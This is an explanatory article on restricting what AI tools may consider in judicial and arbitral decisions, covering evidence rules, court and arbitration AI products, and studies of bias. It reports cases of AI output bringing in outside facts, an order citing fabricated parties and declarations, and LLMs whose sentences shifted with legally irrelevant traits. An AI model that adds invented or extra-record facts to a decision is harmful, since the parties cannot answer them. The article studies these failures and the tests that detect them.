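# Limits on the information an AI system may use, especially in legal decisions

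## What does it mean to limit what an AI system may consider?

An input limit is any rule or mechanism that restricts the information an artificial intelligence (AI) system may use to produce an output. Such limits matter in legal decisions because the law already restricts what a human decision-maker may consider. A court normally decides a case on the record, meaning the evidence and submissions formally before it, which the parties have been able to see and answer. Anything else that bears on the facts of the case is extra-record information, and a judge who relies on it usually makes an error, even if the information is true. Judges, arbitrators (private decision-makers whom the parties appoint) and government agencies can now consult large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models are trained on enormous amounts of text before they are given a case, and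 many can also search the web, so their answers can include facts that neither side put forward.

*Dutch judge uses ChatGPT to help reach a verdict* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) describes a case in a lower court in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands. Two homeowners disagreed over whether an extra floor on one house had reduced the output of the other's solar panels. The judge asked ChatGPT how long a solar panel lasts and what the average price of electricity was. In the ruling, he estimated "partly on the basis of ChatGPT" that panels from 2009 last 25 to 30 years, and settled on 27.5. A court spokesman replied to critics that ChatGPT was one of several sources and had not determined the result. Some experts, though, put the life of a panel at up to 40 years. A party with evidence for that figure could have used it only if they had learned before judgment that the judge was looking for an estimate.

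### Why the law keeps information from decision-makers

One reason for such limits is the right to answer. In an adversarial system, the parties supply the facts and the judge weighs them, so each side can challenge what the other has submitted. If a fact reaches the judge another way, the parties don't get that chance.

The law also excludes some evidence that the parties want to use. US federal courts admit relevant evidence unless some law keeps it out, and the Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. House of Representatives print, with amendments to December 2024) set out exceptions. Rule 403 lets a court exclude relevant evidence when a danger such as unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof. Rule 404 bars evidence of a person's character when it is used to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. A fact can therefore be true and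 relevant but still off limits, and an AI system would not help the court by finding such a fact and reporting it correctly.

Judicial notice, by contrast, lets a court accept a fact without proof. Rule 201 confines it to facts "not subject to reasonable dispute". The fact must be generally known in the court's territory, or the court must be able to determine it accurately and readily from a source whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question. A fact that sounds like common knowledge can fail this test, as the life of a solar panel does because experts disagree about it. A party who asks in time has a right to be heard on whether the court should take notice. Rule 201 covers only adjudicative facts, which concern the parties to the case, such as who did what, when, and with what intent. It does not cover legislative facts, such as the economic or sociological studies a judge might read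 in deciding what the law should be.

The record often properly discloses characteristics such as race, in a name or a photograph, so confining an AI system to the record does not stop it from considering them. For these characteristics, the law restricts the use of the information, wherever it came from. The Rhode Island Supreme Court, in *In re Amendments to Article V, Rule 1.1* (2026), reminded judges that their duty to act without bias rules out stereotypes, irrelevant references to personal characteristics, and suggestions that race or nationality is connected with crime. It added that AI tools have also shown biases, some of them from training data.

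### Rule 2.9(C) and the judge who goes online

The main American statement of the restriction on judges is Rule 2.9(C) of the Model Code of Judicial Conduct, a template that the American Bar Association (ABA) writes for the states to adopt. Under the version published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, which follows the model wording, a judge "shall not investigate facts in a matter independently" and may consider only the evidence presented and facts open to judicial notice. According to the American Judicature Society (2012), the restriction was in the commentary to the 1990 code until 2007, when the ABA moved it into the text and added a comment extending it to information in every medium, "including electronic".

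In December 2017, the ABA's ethics committee applied the rule to internet searches in Formal Opinion 478. Its best-known hypothetical, recounted in the ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?*, concerns a restaurant worker who sues for overtime pay. The defence lawyer argues that the worker could not have exceeded 40 hours a week because the restaurant keeps limited hours. The judge doubts this, looks the restaurant up, and finds that it is open 15 hours a day, seven days a week, which refutes the lawyer's argument. The search is still improper because the restaurant's hours are central to the claim, so the judge should have asked the parties for evidence of them.

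Raymond McKoski, a retired Illinois judge, explained the committee's two justifications in the ABA Journal's *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases* (2018). The first is that information on the web may be fleeting, biased or false. The second is that a judge who looks for information, even trustworthy information, upsets the division of labour between judge and parties. The second justification matters more for AI, because better technology cannot solve that problem. Even if a search engine never made a mistake, the worker's employer would still have no chance to explain the posted hours. McKoski adds that any fact a judge introduces will help one party and hurt the other, which can make the judge look partial.

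The ban does not stop judges from researching the law online, including cases that neither side cited. They may read up on a general subject, such as environmental contamination, before such a case reaches them, but not to settle its facts. They may look up a lawyer's background, as they once did in a printed directory. They may generally take notice of their own court's files, provided they tell the parties and check that the files concern the same person.

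A judge also may not have someone else do the search. In another of the committee's hypotheticals, an insurer and a property owner dispute the cause of a fire, and a law clerk gives the judge summaries of articles on fire investigation. The committee treated this as the judge's own improper investigation. Rule 2.9(D) requires judges to make reasonable efforts to keep staff within the same limits. Gurevich points out in *How Far Can the Bench Go?* that the opinion defines "judge" as anyone with authority to perform judicial functions. It may therefore apply beyond courtrooms, possibly to arbitration.

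### Why a chatbot's answer raises the same problem

The committee wrote about five years before ChatGPT appeared, and its examples involve people who go looking for a fact. With a chatbot, outside facts can turn up when nobody has asked for them. In the same 2026 guidelines, which are advisory, the Rhode Island Supreme Court explained that outside information may "bleed" into what AI tools produce because they train on material from many sources. The court gave the example of a judge who searches for images of a disputed piece of land and also receives an AI-written account of the site, with details that aren't in the record. Searching for the images already looks like an investigation, though, so the example is less innocent than the court suggests. The court advised judges to review AI output for stray information and take remedial steps when they find some. A review can catch a detail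 that looks out of place, but a plausible one in a summary of a long file is much harder to spot without rereading the file.

Other guidance describes the same risk with varying confidence. *AI & the courts*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), says only that AI material could "arguably" count as outside information under Rule 2.9. The guidelines in Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* say more firmly that a judge who takes information, analysis or advice from an AI tool risks relying on things the parties have had no chance to rebut.

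The law lets human judges use their general knowledge of the world, but not outside knowledge of specific facts about the case. A chatbot, however, can move from one to the other within a sentence. It might correctly explain how overtime works and then add what time a particular restaurant closes.

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order against a state law restricting diversity programmes in public education. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the order cited declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who "do not appear in the record at all and may not even exist". It also named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and attributed to the law four phrases that are not in it. Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool,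 on an early draft that reached the docket by mistake. Nobody has traced each error to the tool, and the appeals court relied on Wingate's explanation. In October 2026 that court vacated his later injunction and sent the case to another judge.

The state's lawyers caught the errors within two days because the false names were in the text, where anyone could check them. If an outside fact had only influenced the judge's view of the evidence, the lawyers would have had nothing in the text to point to.

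### How a language model gets its information

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, which may be a word or part of one). The software picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives judges much the same account, of tools that predict the likeliest next word from their training data. What the model computes can be written as

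*P*(next word | context, weights)

and the two items after the bar are the only places its information can come from.

The weights are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts repeatedly during training so that the model predicts the text of books, web pages and other documents more accurately. Only the weights remain in the model after training. They hold knowledge from training, this field's term for the facts, habits of phrasing and associations that the model can use without being shown any document. This knowledge is not stored as a list of entries with sources, so nobody can simply look up where a statement came from or delete a single entry.

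The context is the text that a model receives at the time of use, such as instructions, documents, and earlier messages. Retrieval and tools are two common ways to add to it. With retrieval, software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context before the model answers. With tools, the model can call other programs, such as a web search or a court's case-management system, and the results are added to the context.

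Every word of the answer depends on both the weights and the context. A judge who uploads a case file and asks for a summary adds to the context without removing anything from the weights. The Pennsylvania board also tells judges that these tools continuously "learn" from what users enter, which is imprecise because ordinary use doesn't change the weights. A provider may, however, store conversations and train a later model on them.

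### Exclusion and the instruction to disregard

Trial lawyers have long had two ways of dealing with forbidden information, and both carry over to AI. The first is exclusion, which keeps the information from reaching the decision-maker. Federal Rule of Evidence 103(d) requires courts, as far as practicable, to run jury trials so that nobody suggests inadmissible evidence to the jury "by any means". The second is an instruction to disregard, which tells the decision-maker not to use information it has already seen. Rule 105 requires a similar instruction when evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another. If a party asks in time, the court must tell the jury to use the evidence only for its proper purpose. Exclusion depends on whoever controls what the decision-maker sees, while an instruction works only if the recipient can obey it, and people often cannot.

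Somebody has to look at evidence to decide whether to exclude it. In a jury trial, the judge does this, and the jury never hears the excluded evidence. A judge sitting alone, or an arbitrator, has to read the evidence and then disregard it if it is excluded. With an AI system, screening can be kept separate from deciding, as in a jury trial, because a clerk or a different program can check the file before the deciding model receives any of it.

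### An example: the builder's invoice

Suppose a builder claims $48,000 on an unpaid invoice for a house extension. The homeowner says the tiling is defective and disputes the sum. A tribunal that applies the federal evidence rules will decide the case on documents alone, and an AI system will draft the decision. The file holds the contract, the invoice, photographs, a surveyor's report and emails. In one email, the homeowner offers $30,000 to settle and attaches a months-old photograph of the tiles.

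Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Compromise Offers and Negotiations*, bars using the offer as evidence to prove or disprove the validity or amount of a disputed claim. The drafters gave two reasons. The first is that an offer may reflect a wish for peace more than a belief that one owes the money, though they conceded that the strength of this argument varies with the size of the offer. The second, which they found more consistently persuasive, is public policy, since people would settle fewer disputes if their offers could be used as evidence against them. So the tribunal must ignore the $30,000 even if it is a good clue to what the homeowner really thinks.

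The rule does not always exclude the email or everything in it. If the homeowner had admitted owing $48,000 and only asked to pay less, the claim would not be disputed and the rule would not protect the offer. The tribunal may also admit the offer for another purpose, such as answering an accusation of undue delay. The photograph existed before the negotiations, so attaching it to an offer does not make it inadmissible, and deleting the whole email may remove admissible evidence.

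A limit on what the system considers could act on this file in four places.

The first is training. This email was presumably not in the model's training data, so leaving documents out of that data would not stop the model from considering the offer. But the model may have learned to associate offering most of a sum with owing it, and it may also have learned typical prices for tiling and perhaps reviews of this builder. A developer could try to leave out such material or adjust the model's weights afterwards.

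The second is the material supplied. Before the file goes to the model, a clerk could black out the offer and leave the photograph. This is exclusion, and it has to cover every copy of the offer and every reference to it, including a later message that begins "As to your $30,000".

The tribunal can also limit which sources the system can search. If the system can search the tribunal's full case files, it may retrieve the unredacted email that the clerk removed from its context. The tribunal could restrict retrieval to a fixed set of approved documents that excludes the unredacted version, and switch off web search so that the system can't find the builder's reviews.

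The last method is to instruct the model and check its output. The tribunal could leave the email in the file, tell the model to disregard the offer, and then inspect the draft. Inspection would catch a sentence that cites the offer as an admission, but it would not reveal that the offer had moved the award towards $30,000 if the draft's stated reasons were about tiling.

A swap test checks for that kind of influence by running two versions of a case that differ in one item and comparing the decisions. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the tester runs each version many times. Here the tester would change the offer from $30,000 to $5,000 and leave every other document unchanged. If the awards fall, the offer is affecting the amount, which is the use that Rule 408 prohibits, even if the drafts show no sign of it.

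## How do courts and arbitrators limit the AI tools they use?

Courts and arbitration bodies that use AI mostly control which documents a model receives, then rely on a person to check what it writes. Two American examples now in use are Learned Hand, which prepares research and draft rulings for judges, and the AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards (the decisions that end an arbitration) for a human arbitrator to finalise. Their operators have described the limits in some detail but have published little about how well those limits work.

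### Learned Hand

In August 2025, Learned Hand, a company that builds AI tools only for courts, announced a contract with the Michigan Supreme Court (Learned Hand, 2025). Its chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, called the platform "a closed universe" that "draws exclusively from verified legal authorities and court-specific guidance".

*California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that two of the state's largest courts had signed up to use an AI tool by February 2026. Los Angeles County Superior Court's contract is worth about $314,000. Six of its judges and their research attorneys use the tool to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative (provisional) rulings. Riverside County's $10,000 agreement covers seven court attorneys who work on civil and probate cases. They mainly use the tool for research memos, and the court's chief executive said that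 nobody there uses it to draft tentative rulings.

A judge or staff member first uploads the case files or connects the platform to the court's case-management system, according to Legaltech Hub's *Learned Hand AI*, an entry in a directory of legal software. The platform extracts relevant facts, using a structure that depends on the type of motion (a party's request for a ruling, such as an order to hand over documents). It also researches the law, analyses the motion, writes a draft and verifies citations. Learned Hand said in its announcement of the Los Angeles project that the software links all outputs to source material in the case file, so a reader can open the document behind a statement.

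The court has its best chance to keep a fact from the model at the start, when the model is given documents. If a clerk uploads five documents, the model has those five to work from. Unless the court restricts it, a connection to the case-management system could give the model access to much more, including inadmissible evidence such as the unredacted email in the builder's case. The research step limits which law the model can use, but not which facts, because it searches only verified authorities. The links help a reader spot a statement that has no source, but they don't keep any information from the model.

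"Closed universe" describes these sources better than the models. Learned Hand uses a combination of general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company can limit the documents it gives the models, but they still have knowledge from their training. A memo about a well-known employer could therefore reflect that knowledge, even if every document retrieved was on the approved list. Testing would have to show how far retrieval prevents this. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, gave a similar reason for not trusting AI to analyse cases: "I don't know all of the inputs that AI is using".

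### What the Los Angeles contract permits

The Los Angeles court has so far limited the tool to civil cases, but its contract includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. The contract names two kinds of criminal motion, those seeking relief after conviction and those asking the court to keep evidence out of the trial (motions to suppress).

A tool with an input limit is hard to use on a motion to suppress, because it has to read about the disputed evidence to help decide whether to exclude it. If the judge grants the motion, the court must keep that evidence out of everything the tool receives for the rest of the case. A human judge also has to learn about the evidence and can't forget it afterward, but a court using an AI system can open a new session and supply a file that omits the evidence, provided somebody has prepared one.

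The contract also lets the court use the tool on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which allows people to challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was affected by racial bias. Two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues in March 2026 that the tool could one day help with these petitions. One judge who attended understood that it might generate tentative decisions, and worried that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". Klapper and the court's executive officer denied having any such plan. A spokesperson later confirmed that the contract allows the tool's use on these petitions but said it had not begun.

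As of May 2026, Learned Hand said it tested for accuracy and bias but had not published the results. Its customers have also run their own tests. Before the contract, users in Michigan compared the tool's output with the court's own work on past cases. Los Angeles says it tests the tool on motions its judges have already decided, not on live cases, although the contract also allows live testing. It reviews the tool every quarter against the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research and neutral writing.

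Comparisons with past work can show whether a memo finds the right law and reaches a sensible conclusion. They are less useful for detecting outside information, because a memo can reach the same conclusion as the court for reasons the court wasn't allowed to consider. The Michigan Supreme Court's opinions are also public, so the answer may have been in a model's training data. Klapper argues that machines have an advantage over people even if they are biased, because "we can test it". That is a fair point, and swap tests would be one way to do it. But so far the public has only the company's word that it has run tests, and cannot see the results.

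The parties may not know that a tool was used on their case. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, so a judge who rewrites a few paragraphs of an AI draft would apparently not have to disclose its use. Neither court would say whether people knew their cases were used for testing. A party who doesn't know about the memo can't exercise the right to answer the facts in it.

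### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers private arbitrations, released its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). In July 2026 the AAA's *AI Arbitration Explained* still described it as a tool for construction cases, but the AAA's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, now also offers it for two-party commercial cases decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The page advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time but gives no figures for accuracy.

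Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files a submission with evidence and legal authority, the respondent answers it, and the claimant may reply. Rule R-6(c) limits both the AI and the human arbitrator to the positions, arguments and evidence in those submissions.

R-6(c) keeps out only information that the parties leave out of their submissions. Suppose the builder's submission includes the homeowner's $30,000 settlement offer. The AI may then consider the offer, and the rules set out no procedure for striking part of a submission. The homeowner can object in the response, but the model would presumably receive the objection together with the offer. The offer would not be excluded, and at best the model would be instructed to disregard it.

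The timetable leaves another gap, because the claimant's reply may contain new evidence and a respondent who has made no counterclaim has no scheduled submission in which to answer it. The builder could, for example, include a new photograph in the reply. The homeowner might raise the problem in the later feedback stage, and the AAA or the human arbitrator can deal with situations the rules don't cover. One purpose of a record is to ensure that each side can respond to the other's material, but neither of these options guarantees that.

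Once the submissions are in, the AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and that side confirms or corrects the summary. The AI also writes an account of the whole case with the main issues and a timeline, and the parties comment on it for the human arbitrator. The parties see nothing more until the award. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, analyses them, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award. The draft includes citations to the record, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

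The parties are good at catching omissions when they review the summary. A homeowner will probably notice if it omits their surveyor's report, and this matters because a fact omitted early may never reach the award, even though nobody has ruled it inadmissible. The parties are much worse at catching additions, because the AI would most likely introduce an outside figure, such as a cost for tiling, in the analysis or the draft award, which they never see. The human arbitrator would have to find it by comparing the draft with the submissions.

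### What the AI Arbitrator brings from elsewhere

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also gave the system information from outside the parties' submissions. According to its *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*, the AAA trained the tool on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. "Trained" could mean that the AAA adjusted a model's weights or, more loosely, that it used the awards to write and test prompts. Either way, decisions in other people's disputes have shaped how the tool handles a new one. It is also unclear from these launch materials what the AAA used to prepare the tool for commercial cases.

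Training the AI on past awards is in some tension with a rule that it will consider only the parties' submissions. The AAA could reply that human arbitrators also bring years of experience to a case, and that nobody calls this extra-record information. That is reasonable for general knowledge, such as how construction contracts usually allocate delay. But the AAA's rules give parties some protection against what a human brings, by requiring the arbitrator to disclose interests and relationships that might raise doubts about impartiality, and the AAA will replace an arbitrator if a party objects on such grounds. The rules give parties no comparable way to examine or challenge the past awards used to train the AI.

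Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that awards are often confidential, so the set an institution uses for training may be incomplete or selective, and outsiders can't tell. If past arbitrators consistently favoured certain contract clauses, the AI might favour them too. Gorer does not measure this risk. A tester could give the system pairs of disputes that differ only in a clause that past awards favoured, but would first need to know what those awards contain.

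In *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, a March 2026 interview from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), its chief information officer, Diana Didia, described further technical limits. She said the models are "constrained to defined corpora", meaning fixed collections of text, and the system uses retrieval to support its legal reasoning. She did not identify the collections. They matter because R-6(c) mentions position, argument and evidence but not law, so it doesn't clearly settle whether the AI may rely on a case that neither side cited. A limit that worked in earlier tests could fail after the underlying models change, and Didia said operators must revalidate a system when that happens. She also said that many organisations cannot see which models their tools run on.

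The human arbitrator is the final safeguard, but the AAA's descriptions of that role vary. The product page describes the AI as mainly an analytical and summarising tool. Under the rules, however, both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", and Didia said that it proposes outcomes for the arbitrator to validate. This matters for an input limit because an arbitrator who forms a view from the submissions before reading the draft is well placed to notice a fact that is not in them, whereas one who starts from the draft may accept that fact along with the reasoning. Gorer warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. The arbitrator also has little time, since the award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback.

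A party who suspects that the limit failed will find it hard to prove, because parties who use the rules agree not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee to testify in related court proceedings. Courts may still intervene. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI.

### Rules on sources, tasks and confidentiality

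Guidance for courts limits AI tools in several ways that are easy to confuse. Limits on sources restrict what information may go into an answer, while limits on tasks restrict what a judge may use the answer for. Confidentiality rules mainly control what information leaves the court, so a tool can keep every document secret and still add facts from its training.

In December 2025, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, issued its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts*. The guidelines recommend that AI systems use only certified official legal sources, check legal citations automatically and warn the user about content they cannot verify. They also recommend that courts document the sources a model uses and that a system be able to identify the source of each statement. The restriction to official sources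 applies to law, and the guidelines have no equally explicit rule for facts. A tool could therefore comply with the restriction and still add a fact from its training, such as how long a solar panel lasts.

The guidelines' limits on tasks are stricter. Judges should not delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI, which may do only preparatory work. The guidelines also advise against using it for novel questions of interpretation, and confine it to technical support in matters that involve minors, fundamental rights or loss of liberty. A European court that followed this advice could not use a system like the AAA's, which analyses the evidence and proposes an outcome, although the guidelines do not address private arbitration. It would also have to restrict the use of AI on motions in criminal cases much more than the Los Angeles contract does.

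Preparing a decision is hard to separate from making one, though. CEPEJ accepts that AI could summarise files, identify the disputed issues and, at an advanced stage, propose drafts in highly standardised procedures. But a summary of a long file has to omit things, and choosing what to omit is partly a judgment about which evidence matters. A judge who reads only the summary has delegated some of that judgment, even if the tool never recommends a result. CEPEJ says judges should verify summaries and keep consulting the underlying documents, but doing this thoroughly will reduce the time they save.

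To protect confidentiality, CEPEJ wants contracts to prohibit providers from training models on judicial data without express authorisation, and courts to control their data. It also suggests replacing names and other personal details with pseudonyms before loading a file. This protects privacy and also partly limits the AI's input, since a name may disclose a person's sex or ethnic background. The AAA, in much briefer rules, promises to keep the arbitration confidential and describes the AI's access to case data as "limited and secure".

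Some of these limits can run in software, while others depend on a person following a rule:

| Limit | Kind | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Hand: research only in verified authorities | Sources | Software, on the company's account |
| American Arbitration Association: only the parties' submissions | Sources | Software can control the documents supplied; the human arbitrator must follow the rule |
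| CEPEJ: only certified legal sources | Sources | Software, if a court buys or builds it |
| Learned Hand in Los Angeles: judges make the final decisions | Tasks | The judge |
| American Arbitration Association: a human finalises the award | Tasks | The signing step; the depth of review rests on the arbitrator |
| CEPEJ: no delegation of reasoning or evidence assessment | Tasks | The judge |
| CEPEJ: pseudonyms before a file is loaded | Confidentiality | Software or court staff |

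Software is well suited to enforcing limits on sources because a program can check which collection a document came from. A program can also require a signature before releasing an award, but it cannot check whether the person who signed weighed the evidence or merely agreed with the draft.

Disclosure would give the parties some ability to check how AI was used, but the rules on it differ sharply. CEPEJ says parties have the right to know which parts of a decision AI helped with. The policies in Los Angeles and Riverside would leave most such help undisclosed. The AAA falls between these positions, because the parties know from the start that an AI will draft the award but never learn which parts of the final text it wrote.

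Many courts don't have purpose-built software. CEPEJ surveyed Council of Europe member states in October 2025, and 46% of the 33 that replied reported using generative AI in their courts. Of those, 74% named standard products such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, and 52% named customised ones, with some using both. CEPEJ warns that generic products usually have no connection to verified legal databases. A judge who puts a case file into one may have no way to limit its sources except to write "use only these documents" in the prompt.

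## Can a model disregard something it has read?

A judge who can control only the prompt could leave the homeowner's $30,000 settlement offer in the builder's file and tell the model to ignore it. Human judges and jurors are the natural comparison, because a model could ignore the offer imperfectly and still do as well as the people it assists.

### How well people disregard evidence

American law presumes that judges can disregard inadmissible evidence. In *Harris v. Rivera* (1981), the US Supreme Court said that judges sitting without a jury routinely hear evidence that they are "presumed to ignore". Many judges have doubted that jurors can do the same. Learned Hand, the appeals judge whose name the AI company shares, called disregarding evidence a "mental gymnastic" beyond the powers of jurors or anybody else.

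Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested whether judges can disregard inadmissible information by giving them hypothetical cases with or without it. The judges had trouble ignoring a conversation protected by lawyer-client privilege, a demand made in a settlement conference, an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal convictions, and information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing. This information affected their decisions even when they had been reminded that it was inadmissible or had ruled it inadmissible themselves.

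The judges did manage to ignore information obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer. What a search had turned up also didn't sway their decisions about whether the police had had good enough grounds for it. No obvious rule explains the difference. Lawyer-client privilege and the right to a lawyer both keep out evidence for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy, yet the judges could ignore only the evidence obtained by violating the right to a lawyer. The settlement result matters most for the builder's case because it suggests that a human judge who read the $30,000 offer would struggle to ignore it too.

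Jurors also have trouble disregarding information they have been told to ignore. A 2006 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) by Steblay and colleagues covered 48 studies and 8,474 participants. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably affected verdicts and that a judge's instruction to ignore it "does not effectively eliminate" the effect, according to *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (2024), by Engel, Golder and Rahal.

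Engel and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 1,432 US residents acted as jurors online. The defendant was accused of theft, or of theft and arson, and the case was deliberately ambiguous. Some participants also heard inadmissible evidence, either about the defendant's criminal past or from an unauthorised wiretap of his phone. The wiretap made guilty verdicts much more likely. To the researchers' surprise, a previous conviction never had a significant effect.

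They then tried four ways of countering the evidence: a plain instruction to ignore it, an instruction that admitted this was hard and encouraged people to try, an explanation of why a fair trial required ignoring it, and a cash bonus for reaching the same verdict as most people who had never heard it. The measures had some effect but did not cancel the bias, so the problem is probably not just a lack of motivation.

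Psychologists have proposed several explanations. Some jurors care more about reaching the right verdict than about following the rules, so they use whatever seems informative. Trying to suppress a thought can also make it come to mind more easily. Or the evidence may already be part of a juror's overall picture of the case when the instruction comes, so the juror can no longer separate it out. Language models don't have a juror's motives, but this last problem has a rough counterpart in the way they process text.

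### Why an instruction doesn't delete anything

Most large language models are transformers, a design in which each token draws on earlier ones through a calculation called attention. For the token it is processing, the model gives every earlier token a score, *s*, which reflects how relevant that token is at this point. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

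Each earlier token contributes information in proportion to its weight. The exponential function used to compute the weights is always positive, so a weight can be tiny but never exactly zero. If "$30,000" scores 10 points below another token, it gets about 1/22,000 of that token's weight. The model repeats the calculation in dozens of layers, each with its own scores, so a token with almost no weight in one layer may have much more in another. Some models save computing power by limiting attention in certain layers to nearby or high-scoring text, but these limits don't depend on whether evidence is admissible.

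The offer can also influence the answer indirectly. The model's internal representation of each token reflects the text before it, so if the surveyor's report comes after the email, the representation of the repair costs may reflect the offer. The offer can then affect later steps through the report, even if those steps give the email itself almost no weight.

An instruction to disregard a piece of text adds tokens to the context without removing any. It can still work, because developers train models to follow instructions, and the added tokens can change the calculation enough that the text has no noticeable effect on the answer. But the model first has to identify the text that the instruction refers to. Holtzman and West (2026) suggest in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that information is hard for a model to hide for this reason, since the model must attend to a word in order to avoid it. This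 is a hypothesis, and experiments are needed to measure how much influence remains, because the mathematics of attention doesn't show it.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with 31 US federal judges by repeating an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on those judges. The case was an appeal based on the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general. A trial court had convicted the defendant of aiding war crimes by supporting an allied army. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

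The experiment used a 2 × 2 design, varying the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received a precedent that required proof of specific direction, which favoured reversing the conviction, while the other half received one that did not require it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The defendant's later conduct was legally irrelevant to the appeal. Posner and Saran concede that a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence of his earlier state of mind, but none of the judges gave that as a reason.

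The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. GPT-4o, by contrast, was about 22 points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent favoured reversal, and the defendant's character made no significant difference over 100 runs, 25 for each version. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld it every time, while the judges did so about 40% of the time. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

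However, nobody had told GPT-4o to disregard the defendant's character, so the experiment shows how the model treated an irrelevant detail by default, not whether it could follow an instruction to disregard it. When Posner and Saran did change the instructions, the model's decisions changed in ways that the wording didn't suggest. They told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, as real judges often do. It still showed no significant sympathy effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. They also asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. It then agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the reverse of what the judges had done.

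The results for newer models were mixed. GPT-4o could not fit the full trial judgment and precedent into its context, so it worked from summaries, as did two other models. None of the three showed a sympathy effect. Four models read the full texts, each at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Gemini 3 Pro showed no sympathy effect at either setting, Llama 4 Scout showed one at both, and GPT-4.1 showed one at a single setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a reversed effect at one setting and none at the other.

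Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have removed the subtle cues about the defendant. Their own design makes that unlikely, because those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. Differences between the models seem a more likely explanation. If so, a court can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran moved to a more ordinary dispute. The plaintiff is seriously injured in a car accident while the defendant is driving, and the court must choose between Kansas law, which caps some damages, and Nebraska law, which doesn't. Sympathy didn't affect any of the eight models they list, but it hadn't influenced the 61 judges in the original experiment either, so this was an easier test. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout followed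 it in only half of their decisions, even though sympathy didn't affect them either.

### Irrelevant facts that do change outcomes

A much larger study, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), had less reassuring results. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese court documents and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. This produced 177,100 versions covering 65 attributes. They left out cases in which the law makes an attribute relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case, and then had the models sentence the defendants.

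In the main test, which used 15 models at the least random setting, changing an attribute changed the outcome in more than 15% of documents on average. Some of these changes were random, since outputs vary even at this setting, so Hu and colleagues checked whether an attribute consistently raised or lowered sentences. With 96 such comparisons per model and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant results for each model. Fourteen of the 15 models produced significantly more than that.

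The biases often matched those that researchers have found in human courts. When a defendant's sex affected the sentence, women generally received shorter terms. People registered as rural residents tended to receive longer ones. The models that predicted real sentences more accurately also tended to be more biased, which suggests that they had learned the courts' biases as well as the law. None was very accurate by a court's standards, and the average error across all the models was more than five years.

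*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for two biases found in people, including the halo effect, in which an impressive trait affects judgments about something unrelated. In a discrimination case, the models awarded employees roughly one and a half to three times as much when the employer was prestigious, compared with three times in the human benchmark. The prestige of an expert witness's university affected the models much less than it affected people.

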